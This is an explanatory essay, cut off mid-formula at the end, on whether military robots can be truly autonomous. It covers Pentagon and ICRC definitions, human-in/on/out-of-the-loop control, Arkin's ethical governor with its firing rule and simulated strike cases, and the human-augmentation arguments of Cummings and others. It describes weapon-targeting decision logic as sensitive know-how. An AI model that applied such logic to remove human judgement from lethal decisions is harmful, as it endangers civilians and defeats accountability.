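# Military robots: can they be truly autonomous, or should automation augment human skill?

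## What autonomy and automation mean in a military robot

Military robots are uncrewed machines that armed forces use to scout, carry supplies, clear mines and attack. People steer many of them remotely. In others, software controls flying, searching, aiming or firing for some or all of a mission. The dispute is about the tasks that can kill someone. Some hold that machines can share or take over the judgement a person would otherwise make before a weapon strikes. Others argue for augmentation, meaning automation that lets people perceive, consider and do more while the judgement stays with them. A third group denies that any military robot is truly autonomous, even if its makers call it that.

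A person who must approve a strike has a chance to notice that the truck in the picture is an ambulance, and a court or commander can later ask that person to explain the decision. Software that chooses the target and when to strike removes that chance and makes an explanation harder to get. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, linked the loss of human judgement over life and death to risks for civilians and combatants, the danger of escalation and difficulty in complying with that law.

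In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text says that humans initiate actions in current practice and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Meanwhile, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, and the dispute went to court, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The glossary of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has no entry for "fully autonomous". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need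 an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats it as a serious gap in policy that people are arguing over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what they are.

### The official definitions

Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do, following procedures that engineers have fixed or that software has learned from examples. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a set height is an example. Engineers tend to speak of autonomy when a machine also responds to its surroundings without a person steering it. The ICRC (2019), reporting on a meeting with robotics experts, described autonomous robots as operating without human intervention, "based on interaction with their environment". The line between the two is blurry, since a thermostat also interacts with its environment.

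Officials also use "autonomous" to mean simply that a machine has no crew aboard. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose approved mission includes the phrase "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A drone that a pilot flies by video link from a bunker is unmanned, but it has no autonomy in choosing its target.

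The predominant definition for weapons is narrower. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition said "human operator", but Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the newer text still defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" changes less than it might seem. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 wording is still the one to work from.

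The meaning of that wording depends almost entirely on "select". The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So if an officer picks out three tanks on a road and fires a missile at them, the missile is *semi-autonomous* because a person selected the targets. If the officer sends the same missile to hit any tank of that model in the valley, it is an autonomous weapon, even though the officer has specified the kind of target and the place.

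A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon over the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). Only the decision about which targets to attack must remain with the operator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* makes the same distinction, so its definition of autonomous weapons excludes ordinary drones, fire-and-forget bombs and even loitering munitions (drones that circle until the moment to strike) when a person has designated the target beforehand.

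Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends as much on how it is used as on its design. The directive counts a missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only the intended target will be in view when the seeker switches on. With careless tactics, the same missile would be selecting a target from whatever it found. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that the American categories are too imprecise because many existing weapons fit several of them, depending on their operating mode. Its example is C-RAM, which defends against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

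The ICRC's standing position defines nearly the same class of weapons differently, as systems that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Sensors and software compare the surroundings with a *target profile*, a generalised description of what to hit. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, defines the profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. A profile might be the outline of a military vehicle or the movement of a person. Because the vehicle or person that matches the profile triggers the strike, as the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains, the user does not choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will strike, when, or where.

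The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by what the operator need not do after activation, while the ICRC explains them by what the user cannot know. The two usually classify weapons the same way. A landmine fits the ICRC's explanation because the victim triggers the explosion and the user does not know who that will be, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines by name.

Neither text is binding worldwide. Governments have discussed these weapons for years under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms, but they still have no agreed definition. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) observed that governments lacked a widely shared understanding of what they were discussing.

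### Four functions and three places for a human

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so definitions that sort weapons into autonomous and not autonomous hide how people and machines divide the work. For the choice of action, the researchers used a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it suggests an action and performs it if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before performing it. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

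Suppose an army sends a small drone to attack armoured vehicles on a stretch of road behind the front. The drone's camera films the road, and its software compares each shape with a target profile and finds a match. Before the drone dives, either a person or the software has to decide that this is the vehicle to attack and that now is the time.

With a human *in the loop*, the drone sends the operator a picture with a box drawn around the vehicle and waits for the operator to approve or refuse the attack. With a human *on the loop*, the software selects the vehicle and starts a ten-second countdown, during which the operator can cancel the attack. With the human *out of the loop*, the crew enters a search area, a time limit and a target profile before launch, and nobody can approve or cancel an attack afterwards, perhaps because jamming has cut the radio link.

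| Function | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Drone's camera | Drone's camera | Drone's camera |
| Analysing it | Software finds a match; operator checks the picture | Software finds a match; operator checks if time allows | Software alone |
| Choosing to attack | Operator | Software, unless the operator cancels | Software, within limits the crew set before launch |
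| Carrying out the attack | Drone | Drone; operator can still call it off before the countdown ends | Drone; nobody can call it off |

The drone performs most of the tasks in every column, and the only real difference is who decides to attack. Moving the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop" raises the drone from level 5, where it attacks only if the operator approves, to level 6, where it attacks unless the operator objects. The two levels may have the same result when an operator is watching one drone in a quiet hour, but not when the operator is watching twenty drones with a ten-second countdown.

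The model also separates cases that the loop vocabulary treats alike. An operator who picks out a tank in raw video unaided and one who presses a button after software has put a box marked "tank" on the screen are both in the loop. The second operator still makes the choice, but has handed over nearly all the analysis behind it. The software need not be aboard the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, goes further and proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right and rewriting the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon accordingly.

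Writers also disagree over which label fits which level of human control. The Pentagon calls the in-the-loop drone semi-autonomous and the on-the-loop drone autonomous, of the *operator-supervised* kind. *Warfare* (2026), an entry in a reference work on artificial intelligence, instead calls on-the-loop weapons semi-autonomous and keeps "fully autonomous" for those out of the loop. It gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set zone. A commander can switch the gun off, but the entry doesn't count this as having a human on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and a person cannot keep pace with it. The Pentagon's directive requires that people be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so an off switch that nobody can reach in time is not enough.

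The remaining question is whether the crew that set the area, the time limit and the profile decided to kill whoever was in the vehicle. American policy tends to imply that they did. It calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that a person satisfies this by assessing the operational environment and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own, with no human required in the loop. The ICRC sees the same arrangement as a loss of human control and judgement. Much of the disagreement about military robots stems from this question, and better definitions will not settle it, because both sides can describe the drone's flight in the same words.

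### Three senses of "true autonomy"

People who ask whether a robot is *truly* autonomous may have any of three things in mind.

In the most modest sense, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets with no further human input. The official definitions use this sense, which requires no great intelligence. The sentry gun qualifies, and *Warfare* adds the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise notes that the definition covers mundane weapons that have existed for decades as well as futuristic ones.

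In a more demanding sense, an autonomous robot can cope, unsupervised, with situations that nobody foresaw. Britain's Ministry of Defence came close to this definition in 2011, when it required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction" and accepted that its individual actions might not be predictable. If such a system were watching a bridge to keep enemy armour from crossing a river, and the bridge collapsed, it would presumably go to watch the ford instead. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, from the US Air Force's Air University, interprets the British wording as requiring something close to general artificial intelligence. The American directive does not require this. It lists unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and it requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits to break off or ask an operator.

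In its strongest sense, autonomy means choosing one's own goals. A robot with this kind of autonomy could consider the purpose of its mission and reject it or choose another. *Warfare* imagines a machine with something like moral agency, which would have "a loop of its own", and states that none exists; today's weapons are tools used by operators. Some critics conclude that it is misleading to call any machine autonomous.

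The sentry gun acts without intervention, but it cannot cope with a child who runs into its zone after a ball, and its only goal is the one its makers gave it. A robot can also handle unforeseen events without being an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense, as when a scout vehicle finds its own way round a landslide but waits for a person's approval before it fires. An engineer can therefore rightly call the sentry gun autonomous because nobody approves its shots, and a philosopher can rightly deny it because the gun cannot question its orders.

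Published sources disagree in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", while *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that decades-old equipment already meets the definition. They are easiest to reconcile if the *Primer*'s description applies only to weapons more capable than a sentry gun.

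Coping with unforeseen situations matters most in applying two rules of the law of war. The first, *distinction*, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so a uniform or a vehicle's outline is not always enough to identify a lawful target.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The attacker must compare these two unlike things beforehand, using the information reasonably available.

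A target profile can help the drone over the road with part of the first task by distinguishing tanks from tractors. It doesn't include estimates of how many people are sheltering in the house beside the tank, or how useful destroying the tank would be that afternoon. Either a person has to make those estimates before launch for every vehicle the drone might encounter, or software has to make them during the flight.

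## The case that machines can share or take over lethal decisions

People who would let software make those estimates during the flight disagree about how much else to hand over. Some want machines to fight beside people and share the decisions. Others expect machines to replace human judgement in most of the fighting, while people choose the aims and set the limits. Both views depend on machines deciding well. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has given the most detailed argument that they would, which is that a machine could obey the law of war more reliably than a frightened or angry soldier.

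### Sharing decisions, or replacing the people who make them

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, made the case for sharing decisions with machines in its 2016 study on autonomy. In the Board's view, a machine has autonomy when a commander delegates a decision to it and lets it act within certain boundaries. The machine must also be able to devise several courses of action and choose among them based on its goal and surroundings, so a machine that only follows fixed rules is not autonomous.

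Suppose a pilot flying with four uncrewed aircraft decides to destroy an air-defence battery. Software on the aircraft then determines almost everything else, including which aircraft attacks which launcher and when. Under the Pentagon's directive, the aircraft would still count as semi-autonomous.

Project Alpha, a small team at US Joint Forces Command, went further. At the time, the command developed ways for the American services to fight together. Its *Military Robots of the Future* (2003) described the team's study of robots that could replace people in "many, if not most combat functions". The study, "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop", suggested that autonomous, networked robots might be the norm on the battlefield by 2025. Gordon Johnson, who led the work, called them tactical autonomous combatants and expected them to operate with "some limited human supervision".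 He confined the idea to individual fights, and people would still plan campaigns and decide strategy.

In *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Johnson explained how the machines would make decisions. Commanders would give them broad missions, which they would cooperate to complete, making their own decisions within rules of engagement programmed in advance. His conditions were that the robots had to serve national security at least as well as people, keep soldiers out of danger and save money. He also said that they would not replace humans on the battlefield, and compared them to the first tanks, which armies wasted as long as they treated them as substitutes for horses. So the project would keep people in the fight, despite being named for removing them, but would leave them much less to decide.

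Johnson gave the example of a robot in a city that detects a shot, locates the shooter to within one metre and fires back in a fraction of a second. Anyone who shot at American forces, he said, would die. People would make the decision to kill when they wrote that rule, perhaps months earlier, and the robot would only have to find where it applied. But a microphone can locate a gunshot without establishing who fired, or why. The shooter might be a policeman or an allied soldier, and the one-metre margin of error is roughly the distance to a person standing beside him.

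The forecast for 2025 looks too early for weapons if the Congressional Research Service was right that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development in 2026. But Johnson's term also covered supply vehicles, ambulances and scout aircraft, so the forecast was broader than its title. The project's director, Russ Richards, expected the greatest hurdle to be military culture rather than any technical problem. He pointed out that Patriot missile batteries and ships' close-in guns were "already pretty autonomous".

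*Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001) reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. Adams predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and that there would be too much data for anyone to intervene successfully. People would still make broad policy decisions, but not the decisions in combat. Adams did not entirely welcome this prospect, and thought that armed forces might be moving toward an outcome they did not want but could hardly avoid.

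Later writers call such a war *hyperwar*. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes it as combat in which human decisions are almost absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The article also endorses the US Marine Corps' basic doctrine that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation", because it takes experience to recognise what a problem is. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Andrew Herr (2015) replied to predictions of this kind by noting that analysts had argued as early as the 1960s that human performance would matter far less in future combat. Herr thought claims that humans were becoming obsolete were exaggerated.

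A stronger form of the argument appeared in September 2026 in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal. The article argues that the American military has unrealistic assumptions about how people will behave inside fast AI systems. It predicts that people under pressure will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to the software's recommendations, change its settings without permission or even deceive their superiors. Any modest advantage humans have as decision-makers would then probably disappear. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* adds that armed forces are already fielding weapons that can handle targeting, firing and guidance with no human at any step.

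These writers give reasons to expect that people will decide badly or too late when the machines around them are fast, but those reasons do not show that the machines will decide well. A program that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier could kill the same passengers as a hurried officer who approves twenty strikes at once. Arkin's work matters to this side of the debate because he tries to show how a machine's decision could be lawful.

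### Why a robot might break the law less often than a soldier

Arkin assumed that automation was moving people away from the decision to fire. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) wrote that humans "are being progressively pushed further downstream" in the decisions of autonomous systems, so someone had to make sure the robots kept to moral standards. In 2006 Arkin proposed a project on the subject to the Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to *Communications of the ACM*. He began with a survey, described in Arkin and Moshkina's *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, that asked researchers and other groups what they thought of robots that could kill. Meanwhile, he and Moshkina worked on safeguards for such robots.

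Arkin set out the full argument in a technical report in 2007 and a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, in 2009. The publisher's page for the book quotes his central claim, which he called a research hypothesis: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He asked whether a robot would kill civilians less often than the soldiers who would otherwise be there, and did not promise that it would never kill one. If it would kill fewer, he thought that insisting on perfection would lead to more civilian deaths.

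Arkin had several reasons to expect this. A robot has no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and it does not tire. It need not defend itself, so it can hold its fire while it is unsure who is in front of it. Soldiers under stress also tend to see what they expect and discard evidence that contradicts it, and Arkin thought engineers could build robots without that weakness. A robot working in a squad might also record the squad's violations, which could deter soldiers from committing them.

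For evidence about soldiers, he relied on a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, conducted by a team of Army experts between August and October 2006. For the first time, the team examined ethics as well as mental health. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. One in ten of all respondents reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. More than a third thought torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life, a finding also reported in the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

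These figures are bad, and the truth may be worse because they rest on what troops admitted. They show that human conduct in war is a low bar in some respects. They do not measure how often soldiers who fire a weapon do so unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. The one in ten is a share of people, not of attacks, and it counts those who kicked in a door together with those who beat a prisoner. Without that rate, or a test of robots on the same patrols, Arkin was right to call his claim a hypothesis.

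### How the ethical governor decides

FoAM's *robot ethics*, a web page kept by a group of artists and researchers, reprints the abstract of the 2007 report, which contains four design recommendations. The robot should suppress unethical actions that its own software generates. Engineers should build ethical limits into its behaviour from the outset. After an unethical action, "affective functions" should adapt the robot's behaviour, for example through a computed counterpart of guilt that makes it more cautious. The system should also notify its operators that they are ultimately responsible for deploying it.

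Arkin's group turned the first of these into a program called the *ethical governor*, named after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe bounds. The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the controls that carry them out. When the software proposes to fire, the governor either passes the command on or blocks it. It does not look for targets. The prototype controlled an armed drone in a simulator.

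The system starts by converting data from the sensors, the mission orders and other sources into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The drone's perception software must already have assigned the target to a class, such as combatant, with certainty λ. People set a threshold τ before the mission. If λ is below τ, the drone is not allowed to attack, but it may manoeuvre to get a better look.

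The governor then checks its prohibitions and stops the attack if any of them applies. Some come from the law of war, and changing those requires two separate permissions. Others come from the mission's rules of engagement.

If no prohibition applies, the governor checks for an obligation to fire, such as an order that the drone must engage enemy convoys. Without one, it blocks the attack, even if the law would allow it. This is stricter than the law of war, which permits soldiers to attack combatants without being ordered to.

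Finally, the governor estimates collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches for the release point that would do the least harm, rejecting any point that would break a prohibition. If the harm is still too great relative to the target's importance, the governor switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

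The whole procedure amounts to one logical rule:

fire ⇔ A ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

A stands for the conditions that must hold throughout: the mission authorises lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility. Each F is a prohibition and each O is an obligation. P is true if the search has found a weapon and release point whose expected harm is within the limit. The drone fires only if the conditions in A hold, the target is certain enough, firing breaks no prohibition and meets at least one obligation, and the expected harm is within the limit.

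The limit depends on a score from 1 to 5 for the military necessity of destroying the target. Arkin's group chose these values purely as an illustration:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

In one simulated case, the drone, carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs, finds a small enemy convoy inside its kill zone. A hospital is close by to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a taxi is parked to the south. The drone's control software proposes to attack.

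The convoy counts as identified, so the certainty test is met. No prohibition applies to the convoy where it stands, and the order to engage enemy convoys creates the obligation to attack. The necessity score for the mission area is 2, which allows low collateral damage. The governor starts with the bomb, which the simulation gives a 90 per cent chance of success against such a convoy. It rejects release points where the blast would damage the hospital, because a prohibition covers hospitals. It also rejects those where the blast would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great. It then finds a point that spares both buildings. The blast may kill whoever is in the taxi, but this falls within the limit, so the governor lets the drone drop the bomb.

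In another case, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and the control software again proposed to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so one prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack without evaluating damage.

In both cases the governor followed its rules, and anyone could see afterwards which rule had determined the decision. Few soldiers could explain a decision made under fire so exactly. However, both cases were demonstrations that used a simulated drone and invented weapon data, and *Communications of the ACM* doubted whether the Pentagon would ever use the system.

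### What the governor has to be told

The governor can apply its rules only to the assertions it receives. If the threshold is 95 per cent and the perception software identifies an ambulance as an army truck with 97 per cent certainty, the target passes. The governor does not apply the rule that protects medical vehicles, because it has received no assertion that the vehicle is an ambulance. The same problem arises with a hospital that moved last week into a school that no database lists. The threshold protects people only if identifications made with 97 per cent certainty are right about 97 times in 100, even in smoke, in snow and against an enemy who disguises his trucks.

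Arkin's group openly called accurate identification in the fog of war a major assumption of the research, and thought it would eventually be possible. This was a reasonable division of work, since someone has to design the rules while others improve the sensors. But the prototype could not test the hypothesis about soldiers and robots, because many wrongful killings happen when someone mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and the simulation supplied the identity of the convoy and the taxi.

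His better answer is that a robot can wait before firing. When a car approaches a checkpoint and does not slow down, a soldier has a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb, and his own life depends on the answer. A robot could let the car come right up to it. If the car did carry a bomb, the army would lose a machine. I think this is the most persuasive part of the case for robots in some ground operations, and it doesn't depend on any great advance in software.

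The argument that a robot can take its time is weaker when delay risks more than the loss of the robot. A drone may run low on fuel, a convoy may drive out of reach, and a robot guarding a barracks is protecting the soldiers asleep inside. Project Alpha's machine would lose the advantage of waiting entirely, because it returns fire in a fraction of a second. Arguments for autonomy that stress speed are therefore hard to reconcile with this one.

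### Putting a number on proportionality

Arkin defends the rules themselves by saying that many are easy to state. He told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic need not be deep "because it is so explicit in many cases". The ban on attacking hospitals suits this approach. The governor's version is even simpler than the law, under which a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack. A robot that follows the simpler version will therefore tend to err towards restraint.

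Proportionality is different, because the law has no table of acceptable losses. The governor compares a score for military necessity with a category for expected harm. The comparison is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in choosing the score and the category. If a planner scores the convoy 1 instead of 2, the people in the taxi live. At a score of 5, the governor permits even high collateral damage, and the table sets no upper limit. A target's value can also change within minutes, for example if the convoy turns out to be retreating, but the planner's score stays the same.

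The order of the search causes a further problem. The governor evaluates a weaker weapon only if the stronger one would do too much harm, so it never evaluated the Hellfire missiles in the convoy case. In the simulation's invented data, the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and a Hellfire only those within 20 feet, but a Hellfire has just a 20 per cent chance of success. If the shots are independent, all four missiles together would have had a chance of about 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴). An officer might well have preferred that to killing a taxi driver. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, but the program as designed does not weigh a lower chance of success against less danger to civilians.

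Arkin could reasonably answer that his group offered the values as placeholders, and that a better program could replace both the table and the search. Engineers could fix the search fairly easily. Better values are harder to find because commanders and lawyers disagree about how many civilian deaths a given target justifies. A program cannot settle that disagreement, but it can consistently apply the answer they choose. A person then judges proportionality in advance for a class of situations, and the machine decides which situation it is in.

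Arkin's design requires a person to accept responsibility before the drone may fire. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) built a prototype that advises operators of that responsibility before a mission. A separate moral question is whether an operator can fairly be held responsible for a choice among release points that he never saw.

### Soldiers who hold their fire

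The comparison with soldiers covers their crimes but not their restraint. A soldier who sees an enemy conscript washing at a stream may lawfully shoot him, but may also decide not to. The governor cannot make that choice. It can refuse an attack that the rules forbid or do not require, but it permits the attack once an obligation applies and the other tests are passed. Whoever wrote the orders would have to provide for mercy towards lawful targets in advance, without knowing about the man at the stream.

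The survey contains a hint of this restraint, because attitudes are a poor guide to how often soldiers do wrong. About half of the soldiers and six in ten marines did not agree that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, yet one in ten of all respondents reported mistreating them or damaging property. Some of the rest no doubt kept quiet, but an official who presented the findings also credited good leadership, under which people who "may have a bad thought" do not act on it.

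The military drew a different lesson from the figures than Arkin did. Harben (2007) reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that commanders in Iraq had asked for the ethics questions so that they could improve training. General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces there, wrote to his troops about their values. In *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Department of Defense told Congress of plans for better training in battlefield ethics. If training works, robots will have to meet a higher standard, a possibility that Arkin allows for with the word "currently".

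He also has a reply on restraint. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow tasks, not replace an army, so human mercy would not vanish from the battlefield. And one soldier's mercy does little for a civilian if the next soldier wants revenge. A predictable machine might be safer for people living near the front, if it can identify civilians.

In his 2023 Atlantic Council essay *Autonomous Weapons Are the Moral Choice*, T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel who studies future war, shifted the moral argument from protecting civilians to protecting one's own troops. He argued that if an enemy fields weapons that need no human approval, a country that refuses to do the same will send its soldiers to fight at a disadvantage, and many of them will die as a result. His argument depends on how much human approval slows a weapon down. It also depends on autonomous weapons hitting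 the right targets, so it holds only if Arkin's hypothesis, or something like it, is true.

Saving soldiers may also change how often a country fights. One advantage of robots, according to Johnson, is that the American public, which hates to lose soldiers, would tolerate a longer conflict if only machines were being lost. But more fighting could lead to more unlawful attacks, even if robots behave better than the soldiers they replace. If robots halved the share of attacks that are unlawful, but commanders ordered three times as many attacks because fewer soldiers' lives were at risk, the number of unlawful attacks would rise by 50%.

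## The case that automation should augment human skill

A machine can keep soldiers out of danger without deciding whom to kill. According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the true value of uncrewed systems is "to extend and complement human capability", not to replace people. These systems can watch a road longer than any crew could stay alert, go where a person would probably die, and take over routine work so operators can think about harder problems.

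The Pentagon wanted the Board's task force to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and the task force concluded that the armed forces were neglecting software that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing. Small drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the video. The task force thought existing software could fly the search pattern and raise an alert when something of interest appeared, so that one soldier could run several drones part-time. Augmentation can therefore cut jobs and leave each remaining person with more machines to watch. Its supporters still want that person to decide what the video means and what to do about it.

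### Designing the team as well as the machine

The task force wanted the Pentagon to stop classifying machines by level of autonomy. A drone can be at several levels at once, because it can navigate by itself while one person points its camera and another decides whether to fire. Yet officials had turned scales like the ten-level one into road maps, as if a vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission and progress meant moving up to the next. The task force also thought the scales drew attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator.

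It proposed a framework that makes designers divide each mental task between people and computers explicitly. They start with everyone who depends on the system. An operator controls one vehicle and its sensors, a team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a commander has to understand the whole situation and prepare for surprises. Software might help any of them. Designers then follow the mission through time, because the best division of work may change between launch, search and landing. Finally, they examine five trade-offs that more automation can upset:

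| What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Doing best in expected conditions, and adapting to unexpected ones | The system fails when something surprises it |
| Following a plan efficiently, and checking that it still fits | The team sticks to a plan that events have overtaken |
| Central control, and control spread among units | Coordination takes too many people |
| A close view, and a wide one | Data pile up and decisions slow down |
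| Short-term goals, and long-term ones | People and machines stop working together well |

American drones had run into several of these problems. Planners expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85, day and night, and a single patrol could need 170 people to support it. The Predator, an armed surveillance drone, collected so much data that the armed forces needed 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. These examples support the task force's diagnosis, but they don't show that its framework would have prevented the problems, since nobody had tried it.

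The task force also claimed that people supervise every autonomous system "at some level", and that the software contains the limits its designers chose. This is true even of a drone with the human out of the loop, whose crew set its limits before launch. But with that kind of supervision, nobody can call off the attack when a targeted truck turns out to be an ambulance. The claim is a reminder to commanders that people set the limits, but it doesn't establish that a person still judges each attack, as augmentation requires.

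### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Missy Cummings (2014) gave engineers a way to decide which tasks people should keep. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, had spent more than a decade teaching engineers to consider the human operator, whom many of them saw as a disturbance to design out of the system. She built on Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skill, rules and knowledge, adding expertise and relating all four to uncertainty, which grows when information is missing or unreliable.

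Keeping an aircraft level is a *skill*. The pilot repeatedly compares the actual height, heading and speed with the intended ones and corrects any difference. An autopilot does this better than a person, who struggles to concentrate for more than 20 or 30 minutes and takes about half a second to react.

When a warning light comes on, the pilot looks up the procedure and follows its rules. A computer will follow them more consistently if it has picked the right procedure, but picking the right one can be difficult when several things fail at once.

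*Knowledge* matters when no procedure quite fits. In 2009, birds knocked out both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 after it took off from New York. The captain had to work out quickly whether he could glide to an airport, and chose to land on the Hudson River instead. All 155 people aboard survived. Cummings pointed out that he had help from the Airbus's software, which trims the aircraft and computes the ideal gliding speed when the engines fail.

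Expertise comes from using knowledge in very different conditions. A pilot who has handled many failures has more expertise than one who has flown as many hours without trouble. The more expert pilot can often judge a situation quickly without comparing every option.

Cummings recommended automating skill-based tasks if the sensors are reliable, and rule-based tasks if the rules are well tested. For knowledge-based tasks, software can gather and filter the data. She thought human reasoning was superior for tasks that require expertise, though a computer could still help as a teammate. She cited chess and a robot search task as evidence that a human and a computer together do better than either alone.

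Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, applied the scheme to weapons. An autonomous drone might well destroy a fixed target on a military base, as many countries' missiles already could. She did not think it could determine from live video that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else, because algorithms are *brittle*, meaning that they use only the measurable variables their designers thought to include. If a program identifies fighters by their clothing and weapons and has not been designed to recognize surrender, it will classify a person the same way with or without a white flag.

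The scheme favours experts over machines, but not every operator is an expert. Cummings's own examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice caused false sensor readings and the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. A drone operator with six weeks' training may be closer in expertise to that crew than to the captain who landed on the Hudson. And if software handles every routine flight, fewer operators will get the practice that turns knowledge into expertise, so armies that rely on that expertise in a crisis have to keep developing it at other times.

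### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable because prediction needs both to be useful. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction includes interpreting data, such as identifying the kind of truck in a picture. Judgement means working out which action best serves one's goals and values.

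Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees. The pictures are the data. Software compares them with earlier pictures and predicts a 90 per cent chance that the truck is a rocket launcher and a 10 per cent chance that it is a tanker bringing water to a village. An officer must then judge how much it matters to destroy a launcher, and how bad it would be to destroy the tanker and kill its driver. The action is to fire or hold fire.

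The officer's problem can be written as a sum. If p is the probability that the truck is a launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher and H the harm of destroying a tanker, then attacking does more good than harm on average only if

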